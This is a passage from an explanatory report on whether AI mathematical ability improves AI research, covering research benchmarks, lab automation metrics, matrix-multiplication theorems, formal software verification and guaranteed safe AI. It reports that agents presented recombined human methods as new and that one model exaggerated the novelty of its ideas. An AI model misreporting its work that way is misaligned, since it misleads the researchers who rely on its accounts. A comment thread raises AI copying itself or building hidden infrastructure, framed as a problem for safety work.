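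No model matched the best human methods overall, even after revising its work. The results probably differ from those on AGENT4SCI in large part because the starting points differ. The best published result on a new scientific benchmark often comes from a model that the benchmark's creators trained to show that the benchmark works, and few others may have tried to improve on that result. Specialists had already competed to refine the human methods in *MLS-Bench*.

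Optimization & Theory is the only one of the 12 areas in which the three strongest models all finished above the best human method. The area includes designing optimisers and working with mathematical bounds, so we would expect this result if mathematical skill carried over through shared content. But the area has only 13 tasks, and the two weakest models stayed far below the human score. It may also be easier to make progress on these tasks by trial and error than on, say, training a robot. Opus and GPT-5.4 overtook the human methods only after seeing test results, which suggests that feedback contributed a lot.

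Another experiment weakens the shared-content explanation. When the researchers gave agents background from textbooks and theoretical papers, scores rose only modestly, and ordinary revision of the method could raise them by as much. More knowledge of theory was evidently not the agents' main need, but they might still have benefited from being better at using it, which is closer to what a mathematician learns.

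Truly new methods were rare. Human experts who reviewed the submissions to *MLS-Bench* found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. GPT-5.4 had the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found few new methods in a different set of tasks. It took each model's best solution to each task, for seven models and 36 tasks, and only three of the 252 solutions qualified as new approaches.

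### Where a research run goes wrong

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of a research run models do badly. Their 36 tasks include developing models, speeding up software, solving computational puzzles and writing fast code for chips. An agent starts with a working but deliberately poor program and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic check scores the result from 0 to 1, based on how well the starting program and an expert performed.

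The researchers also scored three parts of each run: framing (how soon the agent's choices led to a good score), execution (how often its changes ran correctly), and feedback control (how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall scores (0.663 and 0.652) and identical framing scores (0.555), but GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini was better at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

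The models had little trouble writing working code. On the seven tasks that involved developing models, they averaged 0.985 for execution, the highest of any category, but 0.743 for feedback control, the lowest. On puzzles, where an agent can usually tell at once whether a change has helped, the feedback control score was about 0.93. This fits the argument that models trained with an automatic checker have more trouble learning from experiments, although seven tasks are too few to establish it.

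The models differed more in their average scores than in their best scores. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 over three runs, well ahead of GPT-5.5, but its best run scored only slightly higher, at 0.790 against 0.772. In formal mathematics, the best run matters more than the average because a developer can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts. But a laboratory that can afford only one large training run needs a model that does well on average. Announcements of solved problems therefore make a model seem more useful to that laboratory than it would be.

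### Choosing experiments and reading the results

Agents often do worse when they have more control over their experiments. On five tasks about the initial training of language models, *MLS-Bench* replaced two full-size test runs with a computing budget that the agent could use freely on models of 51 million to 345 million parameters. A good researcher would use small runs to rule out bad ideas before starting a large one, but most agents' scores fell. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and scored lower.

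AI as Normal Technology describes an experiment in which agents had even more freedom. They received the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original authors found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive but rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or synthetic data, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When they reviewed their own work, they identified many of the faults that the original authors later found, but they added caveats instead of changing direction. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so the rejections are not a neutral measure.

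*SAEScientist-Bench* mainly tests how well an agent interprets measurements. Its tasks use a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into about 131,000 features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Given a concept such as the Portuguese language, the agent writes test sentences, sees which features respond, and chooses one. The benchmark then checks whether the feature responds to Portuguese but not to similar texts, and whether strengthening it makes the model write in Portuguese.

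Agents were nearly as good as the expert reference at finding a feature that responds to the right texts (up to 92.9 against 98.9), but far worse at finding one that changes the model's behaviour (up to 31.5 against 57.8). In one set of runs on the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 chose a feature that did not change the model's behaviour, while Sol chose one with a slightly larger effect than the expert's. Telling correlation from causation is a basic research skill that theorem proving does not exercise.

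### Is the better mathematician the better researcher?

The results do not show that it is, mainly because so few models have taken comparable tests in both fields. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores for two models that also took one of these research tests. None of the studies made the following comparison, and the research scores are on different scales:

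| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | Research results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | InnovationEval: no real gain |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | *Beyond Final Scores*: 0.663, third of seven models; *SAEScientist-Bench*: 54.3, eighth of ten |

Fable 5 is the better of the two models at mathematics, but it took a much harder research test, so its failure does not show that it is worse at research. Even a direct comparison of two models would be weak evidence about whether mathematical skill carries over to research, because the better one at mathematics would also do better at research half the time by chance.

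Sol did slightly better than Fable 5 on the research test they both took. Both proved the theorem about groups, so that result doesn't separate them in mathematics. On *SAEScientist-Bench*, Sol scored 57.3 and came seventh of ten, lower than its proof would suggest and behind models such as Kimi K3 (65.8) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (59.6).

Results from research tests agree somewhat better. AGENT4SCI and *MLS-Bench* rank their three shared models in the same order: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.4. However, two unrelated tests would agree on the order of three models one time in six. Opus 4.7, the next version, also came first in Li and colleagues' comparison. These results fit the pattern that Epoch AI found across benchmarks in 2025, when Anthropic's models were relatively strong at long practical tasks and OpenAI's at hard mathematics. If that was still true of these models, the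 best model at research came from a developer whose relative strength was practical tasks rather than mathematics. Fable 5's lead on FrontierMath shows that such specialities can change within months.

The correlation of 0.80 between *SAEScientist-Bench* and a general index of ability is also inconclusive, because it rests on four models and the index covers much more than mathematics. Within the benchmark, the correlation is 1.0 for finding features that respond to the right texts and 0.4 for finding features that change behaviour. Four models ranked at random would reach 0.4 or more 38% of the time. General ability may predict performance on the first task, which is easier, better than on the second.

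A larger comparison would also have to account for when each model was released. It would have to be done quickly, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

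## What AI laboratories report about mathematics in AI development

AI companies know things about their models that outside testers don't, such as what they were trained on and how much of the company's own research they now do. The companies' reports give good evidence that general training has made models better at mathematics, but hardly any evidence that mathematics has made them better at AI research. AI has also produced new theorems about calculations important in neural networks, but the clearest measured gain in training speed came from tuning a program.

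### From specialised provers to general models

AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, was a specialised system that wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) noted that it had worked without Lean, code or the internet. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a team of three achieved this in two months, using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify. The model solved five of the six problems and responded that it couldn't solve the sixth, which is slight evidence against the worry that rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess.

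OpenAI's results in 2026 followed the same pattern. In May, one of its models refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grows only barely faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows appreciably faster. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or tailored it to search through proof strategies.

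The ten results that included the theorem about sofic groups came from an internal version of Astra, a general model that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean only afterwards, so Lean was apparently used to confirm the arguments, not to find them. The 372 solutions from October also came from a test of a general model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI turned to open problems once its existing mathematics benchmarks were no longer hard enough, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that most of the problems got a single prompt.

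General models have caught up in formal mathematics as well. Numina-Lean-Agent, an open system from January 2026, contains no specially trained prover. Its developers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, access to Lean and a search tool for existing theorems. The system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard examination for undergraduates, and so equalled the best specialised system. This makes sense if writing a formal proof is largely a matter of writing a long program, reading error messages and fixing the faults, because coding agents already do this kind of work.

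So general training evidently helps with mathematics, but there are two reservations. "General" models are not restricted to mathematics, but they still train on a great deal of it, so it is unclear how much the other subjects contributed to their success. They are also much larger than most specialised provers, and an old prover might have done better with the same computing power.

No company appears to have shown the reverse, that a model trained mainly on mathematics does better AI research than a similar model trained differently. This imbalance fits Yang and colleagues' finding that training on other subjects improved a small model's mathematics more than training on mathematics improved its work in those subjects.

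Mathematics may still have helped through the methods developers created for it. Informal proofs, like research results, are hard to verify. If the technique behind the 2025 Olympiad model also works on research tasks, then the Olympiad project advanced AI research even if learning mathematics did not improve the model's research skill. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of research agents trained with and without the technique, so outsiders can't tell whether it works on those tasks.

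### What the companies count

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company adds up the running time of its researchers' agents, including agents launched by other agents, and counts every eight hours as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which could mean four agents running for about six hours each. The ratio measures effort, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends the day finishing a project. Before June, agents' total running time was less than human working time, so the ratio at least tripled by mid-August. OpenAI does not suggest that research tripled too, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

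OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September, though Fortune (2026) points out that this judgement rests on OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases. OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, is much more ambitious.

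Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases, which makes results easier to compare over time. Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

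The 52-fold speedup applies only to the program. A training run that took 52 minutes now takes one, but a researcher still needs as much time to think of the run and interpret it. The result also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than a person at the task, because Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in a week. The test has a fixed goal and an automatic check, much like a theorem in Lean. Models trained on checkable tasks of any kind should do well on it, so a good result doesn't show that mathematics is the reason.

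Two of Anthropic's other measures come closer to research judgement. In one, agents worked on the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The method that two human researchers developed in about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents' method closed 97%. The agents used 800 hours of agent time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The result is still impressive, and far better than Claude Fable 5's in InnovationEval, where the human result to match was a successful published method rather than one week's work.

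The other measure tests decisions in the middle of a project. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about 8 points either way. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than the researchers, but the improvement suggests that its judgement is advancing along with its other skills.

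How much this judgement matters is disputed. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from flashes of insight, and that Claude is already good at this kind of work. If Anthropic is right, skill at checkable tasks covers most of what AI research needs, and it matters less that a model doesn't learn to choose questions from proofs. The two rejected papers in AI as Normal Technology's experiment suggest that judgement still matters quite a lot, at least when nobody has supplied a score to improve.

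Anthropic's broadest estimate is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading work is a stricter standard than writing the code for it, and Claude had already written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. But the 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it will be too high if they count too much work as led by Claude. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure itself, provided that the models applied the same standard throughout.

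All of these measures rose during the same months in which AI settled a series of famous problems, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. Over the same period, researchers were handing more of their work to agents, the agents could work for longer, and the companies had more chips. OpenAI notes that its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that its computing power had also grown significantly. The company credits coding agents for the faster work, and better coding agents are also better at writing formal proofs.

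The companies are best placed to separate these causes, because they could train a model without the proofs and test it on real tasks from their researchers. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

### Matrix multiplication on paper and on a chip

Mathematical results could also help AI development directly, whether or not they improve a model's skill. Matrix multiplication is the obvious place to look, because it takes up most of neural networks' computing time. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be applied repeatedly, and the number of steps then grows as n to the power 2.81.

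Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, by Kasanmascheff, recounts that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve is a search system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the search continues from the best ones. In response to the more excited headlines, the website Mentat points out that Abraham Waksman needed only 46 multiplications in 1970. But Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which isn't generally true when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix, so its saving doesn't compound. AlphaEvolve's saving does compound, and when its method is repeated six times, on matrices with 4,096 rows, it takes 11.6% fewer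 multiplications than Strassen's (1 − (48/49)⁶).

The same DeepMind paper describes a speed-up from a different source, which the company actually used. A chip's fast memory is too small for a large matrix, so the program that multiplies matrices (called a kernel, but unrelated to Lean's kernel) cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing it, which made one important kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

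This is the best evidence so far that one of these systems has sped up AI development, because it links a named change to a named model and a measured gain. It is weak evidence that mathematics was responsible, since the tile rule is a piece of engineering involving matrices and does not rest on a theorem. The effect was also modest compared with what would have happened without the system. DeepMind estimates that such work takes days with the system and would take engineers months without it, so the company got its 1% gain somewhat sooner and could use the engineers for something else.

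OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication are far deeper and have had less practical effect. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach as n grows. By 2026, half a century of work had lowered the best upper bound from Strassen's 2.81 to 2.371177, with recent improvements each changing only the third decimal place or later. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

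A smaller exponent helps only if the constant factor in front of it isn't too large. An algorithm that takes C × n^2.25 steps beats the textbook method when n^0.75 is larger than C. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a common size in language models, n^0.75 is 512, so the new algorithm would be up to 512 times faster if C were 1 and slower if C were above 512. If C were one million, it would be faster only above 100 million rows.

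OpenAI's October proof leaves C unknown because it shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, notes that the proof offers "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, which programmers can try to implement, but one commenter whom thezvi quotes had found no case in which the method is faster in practice. Chip designers have also built their hardware around the textbook method, so a rival has to overcome that advantage too.

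On November 24 OpenAI's model also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 9/4, which settles its exact value. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said the most surprising part was that anyone could prove a limit above 2, the minimum that follows from having to write down n² answers. The proof starts from a different task, checking whether a list contains any repeats. A smaller exponent would make it possible to compress the circuits for this task below the size that the paper proves they need. The result rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September. OpenAI has formalised the exponent in Lean.

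A lower limit can't make anything faster, although it can save people from looking for an algorithm that doesn't exist. This one is very weak for matrices of ordinary size. The paper also gives a minimum for n-by-n matrices, half of n^2.25 rounded up, which OpenAI has not formalised. For 4-by-4 matrices the minimum is 12 multiplications or divisions, and the best known general method uses 48. For 4,096 rows it is about 67 million, roughly a thousandth of what the textbook method needs. The theorem therefore leaves engineers plenty of room for improvement but doesn't show them how to improve their methods.

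One episode should make people cautious about calling such results useless. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers found a second breakthrough, which OpenAI had not announced, in the November paper. As a step towards a limit on matrix multiplication, the model had proved that circuits which check a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Experts had sought a result of this type for Boolean circuits, the idealised form of the logic in a chip, since the early 1970s. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result. If OpenAI overlooked a theoretical consequence this large, it could presumably overlook a practical one, though many more people would be looking for a faster training method.

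### A theorem about an optimiser

Nesterov's accelerated method is closer to everyday machine learning, because developers have long trained neural networks with variants of it. Like gradient descent, it moves downhill, but it also carries some momentum from earlier steps. Yurii Nesterov proved in 1983 that on bowl-shaped (convex) problems, the gap between the current error and the lowest possible error shrinks at least as fast as 1/k², where k is the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps therefore lowers the guaranteed upper limit on this gap by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for ordinary gradient descent.

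That result left open whether the method settles on a single point. Some bowls have a flat bottom with many equally good points, and the method might have drifted along the bottom forever while the error stayed close to its minimum. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu proved with ChatGPT's help that the method does settle on a single point.

The theorem answers a question that had been open for 42 years, but it doesn't change Nesterov's method or its speed. It also doesn't cover real neural networks, because their error isn't convex. A developer might adapt the proof technique to design a better optimiser, but would then have to show by experiment that it trains networks faster.

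### How much a smaller exponent saves

Some new theorems come with an algorithm, but the practical gain can still be close to nothing. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes faster algorithms for two problems on which progress had stalled for decades. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent.

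Claude found the algorithm that does so. It computes selected entries in the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Fast multiplication methods repeatedly split the problem into smaller parts, forming a tree with the actual multiplications at the ends of the branches. Claude's algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. The two researchers had tried this idea with other multiplication formulas and failed. It works with a formula from 1981 because the selected entries share most of the branches they need. Known translations then turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

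The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. Leaving constant factors aside, the new 3SUM algorithm takes about 1.6% fewer steps on a billion numbers. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, this would shorten a 32-year calculation by about six months. For shortest paths in a network with a million points, the saving is about 0.7%.

The new algorithms would halve the work only for a 3SUM list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers or a network of about 10⁶⁰² points. Even the small savings at realistic sizes depend on the new algorithms having the same constant factors as the old ones. If each step of the new 3SUM algorithm took 2% longer, the gain at a billion numbers would disappear. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form, though they expect that others can improve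 the exponents.

The result is relevant to language models because of attention, the calculation by which a model relates each word to the others. Theorists have studied how quickly a program can update this calculation when the input changes. Researchers had argued that, if a certain conjecture about matrices holds, the known methods are about as good as possible when answers must come very fast. The new algorithm refutes the part of the conjecture on which that argument relied. A faster way to update attention may therefore exist, but nobody has derived one from this result.

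## What theorem proving and verification contribute to safety

Theorem proving has so far contributed most to the safety of ordinary software, where AI now writes proofs that used to take experts years. It has contributed less to the safety of AI systems themselves, because nobody knows how to state mathematically everything a safe system must do in the physical world. It could also help with alignment theory, the mathematical study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, but its record there is short. All of these uses require someone to first write down the right thing to prove, and a better prover helps only partly with that.

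### Specification, program and proof

Verifying a program starts with a specification. A person or an AI then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification on every possible input, and a proof assistant checks the proof. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs that someone tried.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any faulty proof. He would rather have AI-written code that comes with a proof than handwritten code.

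The checker can't tell whether the specification is the right one. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts numbers, but requires only that it return an ordered list. A program that throws all the numbers away meets this requirement, and Lean accepts the proof:

```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
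```

The theorem is true, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The engineer should also have required the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
def SortsCorrectly (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that the two lists contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. If the input and output only had to contain the same values, a bad program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would also pass.

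Even the correct specification for sorting doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program can meet it by trying every arrangement of the input until it finds one that is in order. Twenty numbers have 2.4 billion billion arrangements, so a program that checks a billion per second could take 77 years.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For years, seL4 was the standard example of verified software. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires, which took about 20 person-years, or just over half a working day per line. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

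Few organisations can devote 20 person-years to verifying 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer requires years of expert effort. The proofs are too long for any person to have written, at about 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

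The team avoided much of the work of writing specifications by using existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to it. Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications, wrote the proofs, and checked them with Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

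Claude proved the same kind of property for 239 of these test programs. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Along the way, Claude found and fixed several flaws, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

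EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) also lists the proofs' limits. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a mathematical model of Linux, while most phones and personal computers use other chips. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time. One advantage of working on compiled code is that the proofs can't be invalidated by a fault in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip.

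The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the progress, because a program that never crashes can still produce wrong results. A library could meet Claude's specification and still unpack a compressed file into the wrong data, whereas the seL4 proof also covers what the microkernel does. But memory errors are among the main weaknesses attackers use to break into software, so ruling them out in 123 widely used libraries is still very useful.

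A proof also covers only the program it is about. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof about zlib was sound, but an attacker can target a fault in either layer. Keles, who is very optimistic about verification, warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

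Existing provers are evidently good enough for properties like the absence of crashes, so the main need is for more people to use them. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and having definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. It also recommends tools that fit into programmers' normal work.

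Stronger provers would help more with programs that do several things at once. Two processes of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ different orders, and a fault may occur in only one of them. A proof has to cover every order, so the prover usually has to find a property that each step preserves.

### Can a prover help write the specification?

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recently had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software toolkits, mainly in Lean. From a couple of short prompts, Claude produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed real faults. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the result but argue that it doesn't show that the code is correct. The proofs show only that a formal model of the code meets the specification it came with, and that model may differ from the code itself.

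Tolmach and Klaus conclude that, as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and models becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but others agree. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that someone must specify how an application should behave before AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

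A strong prover can at least test a specification. One test is to have it try to prove that an obviously bad program, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list, meets the specification. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak. Another is to have it try to prove that any two programs meeting the specification always give the same output for the same input. This is true of the correct specification for sorting, because two ordered rearrangements of the same numbers are identical. It is false of the weak specification, because a correct sorting program and the empty-list program both meet it.

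Neither test can show what the engineer wanted. A specification that requires numbers in decreasing order also fixes a single output, but it is wrong if the engineer wanted increasing order. Some good specifications deliberately allow several outputs, such as one that lets a route planner return any of several equally short routes.

A program can sometimes generate the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and produces the condition that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models translated and verified 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

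This works because the original code already defines what the translation must do. It would help a company replace old software with a faster or safer version that behaves identically, but any mistake in the old software's behaviour would carry over. A new program has no original to copy, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the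 world model is accurate.

A water tank with an AI-controlled pump shows how the parts fit together. In the world model, customers draw between 0 and 1 metre of water from the tank each minute, and the pump can add up to 1 metre. The safety specification requires the level to stay between 2 and 10 metres.

The proof only has to show that the AI always runs the pump at full power when the level is below 3 metres and always stops it above 9. Below 3 metres, the pump adds at least as much as customers take, so the level can't fall. Between 3 and 9 metres, the level changes by at most 1 metre in a minute, so it can't leave the permitted range. Above 9 metres, it can't rise, and it falls by at most 1 metre. A tank that starts within the range therefore always stays within it.

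If the AI is a neural network too complicated to analyse, engineers could add a small program that overrides it near the limits, and verify only that program. Ammann describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers would certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Many real specifications would also have to include probabilities. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to the system doing nothing.

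The proof about the tank is only as reliable as the world model. If a pipe bursts and drains 1.5 metres a minute, the tank will eventually run dry even with the pump at full power. The proof would still be valid, but the model it relies on would no longer match the real tank.

Tegmark has also proposed looking inside the AI. His talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he thinks it makes it easier to defend a law that would forbid building general AI without at least quantitative safety limits, similar to the rules for selling medicines. However, most of what people ask a language model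 to do lacks the short, exact specification that addition has.

Engineers can already prove some narrower facts about language models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model a company offers to the public is the one the evaluator tested. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning it doesn't accept false claims about which model wrote a reply.

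FlashProve can't show that a reply is harmless, and it needs about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so a person has to compare them. Still, the specification is far easier to write than one for safe behaviour, because which model produced a reply depends only on the computation.

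### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions for a prover to use.

Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the basic laws of physics for everyday life are completely known, and that each branch of engineering has formal models with rules for safe design. He also argued that nobody needs to verify an arbitrary system, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe.

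The argument from physics is weaker than the argument from design. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, because scientists rely on measurements to choose their approximations. An engineer, however, can design the water tank with thick walls and a spare pump, which makes a simple model of it more likely to hold. But nobody designed the human body, or most of the software already in use, to fit a simple model.

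A commenter in the same discussion raises another objection, which would apply even if everything were software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send an innocent-looking series of requests that sets off an unknown fault in a database on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including faults that nobody has found. The commenter thinks proving a piece of synthetic DNA harmless would be harder still. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise thinks the necessary model of biology is far beyond current science.

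Another reader asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro said his aim was narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, for example by proving that a chip can't leak its cryptographic keys. Provably secure chips could also limit how much computing an AI uses and whether it can copy itself. The reader agreed that this could be useful but objected that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro accepted that a hidden AI could be a huge problem.

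Omohundro also reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026, and believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has exceeded that forecast in mathematics. The 123 libraries suggest that Omohundro was largely right about software, but a stronger prover doesn't supply the missing models of biology or of other people's computers. For AI that acts in the physical world, better models and specifications would therefore help more than better provers.

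### ARIA's change of plan

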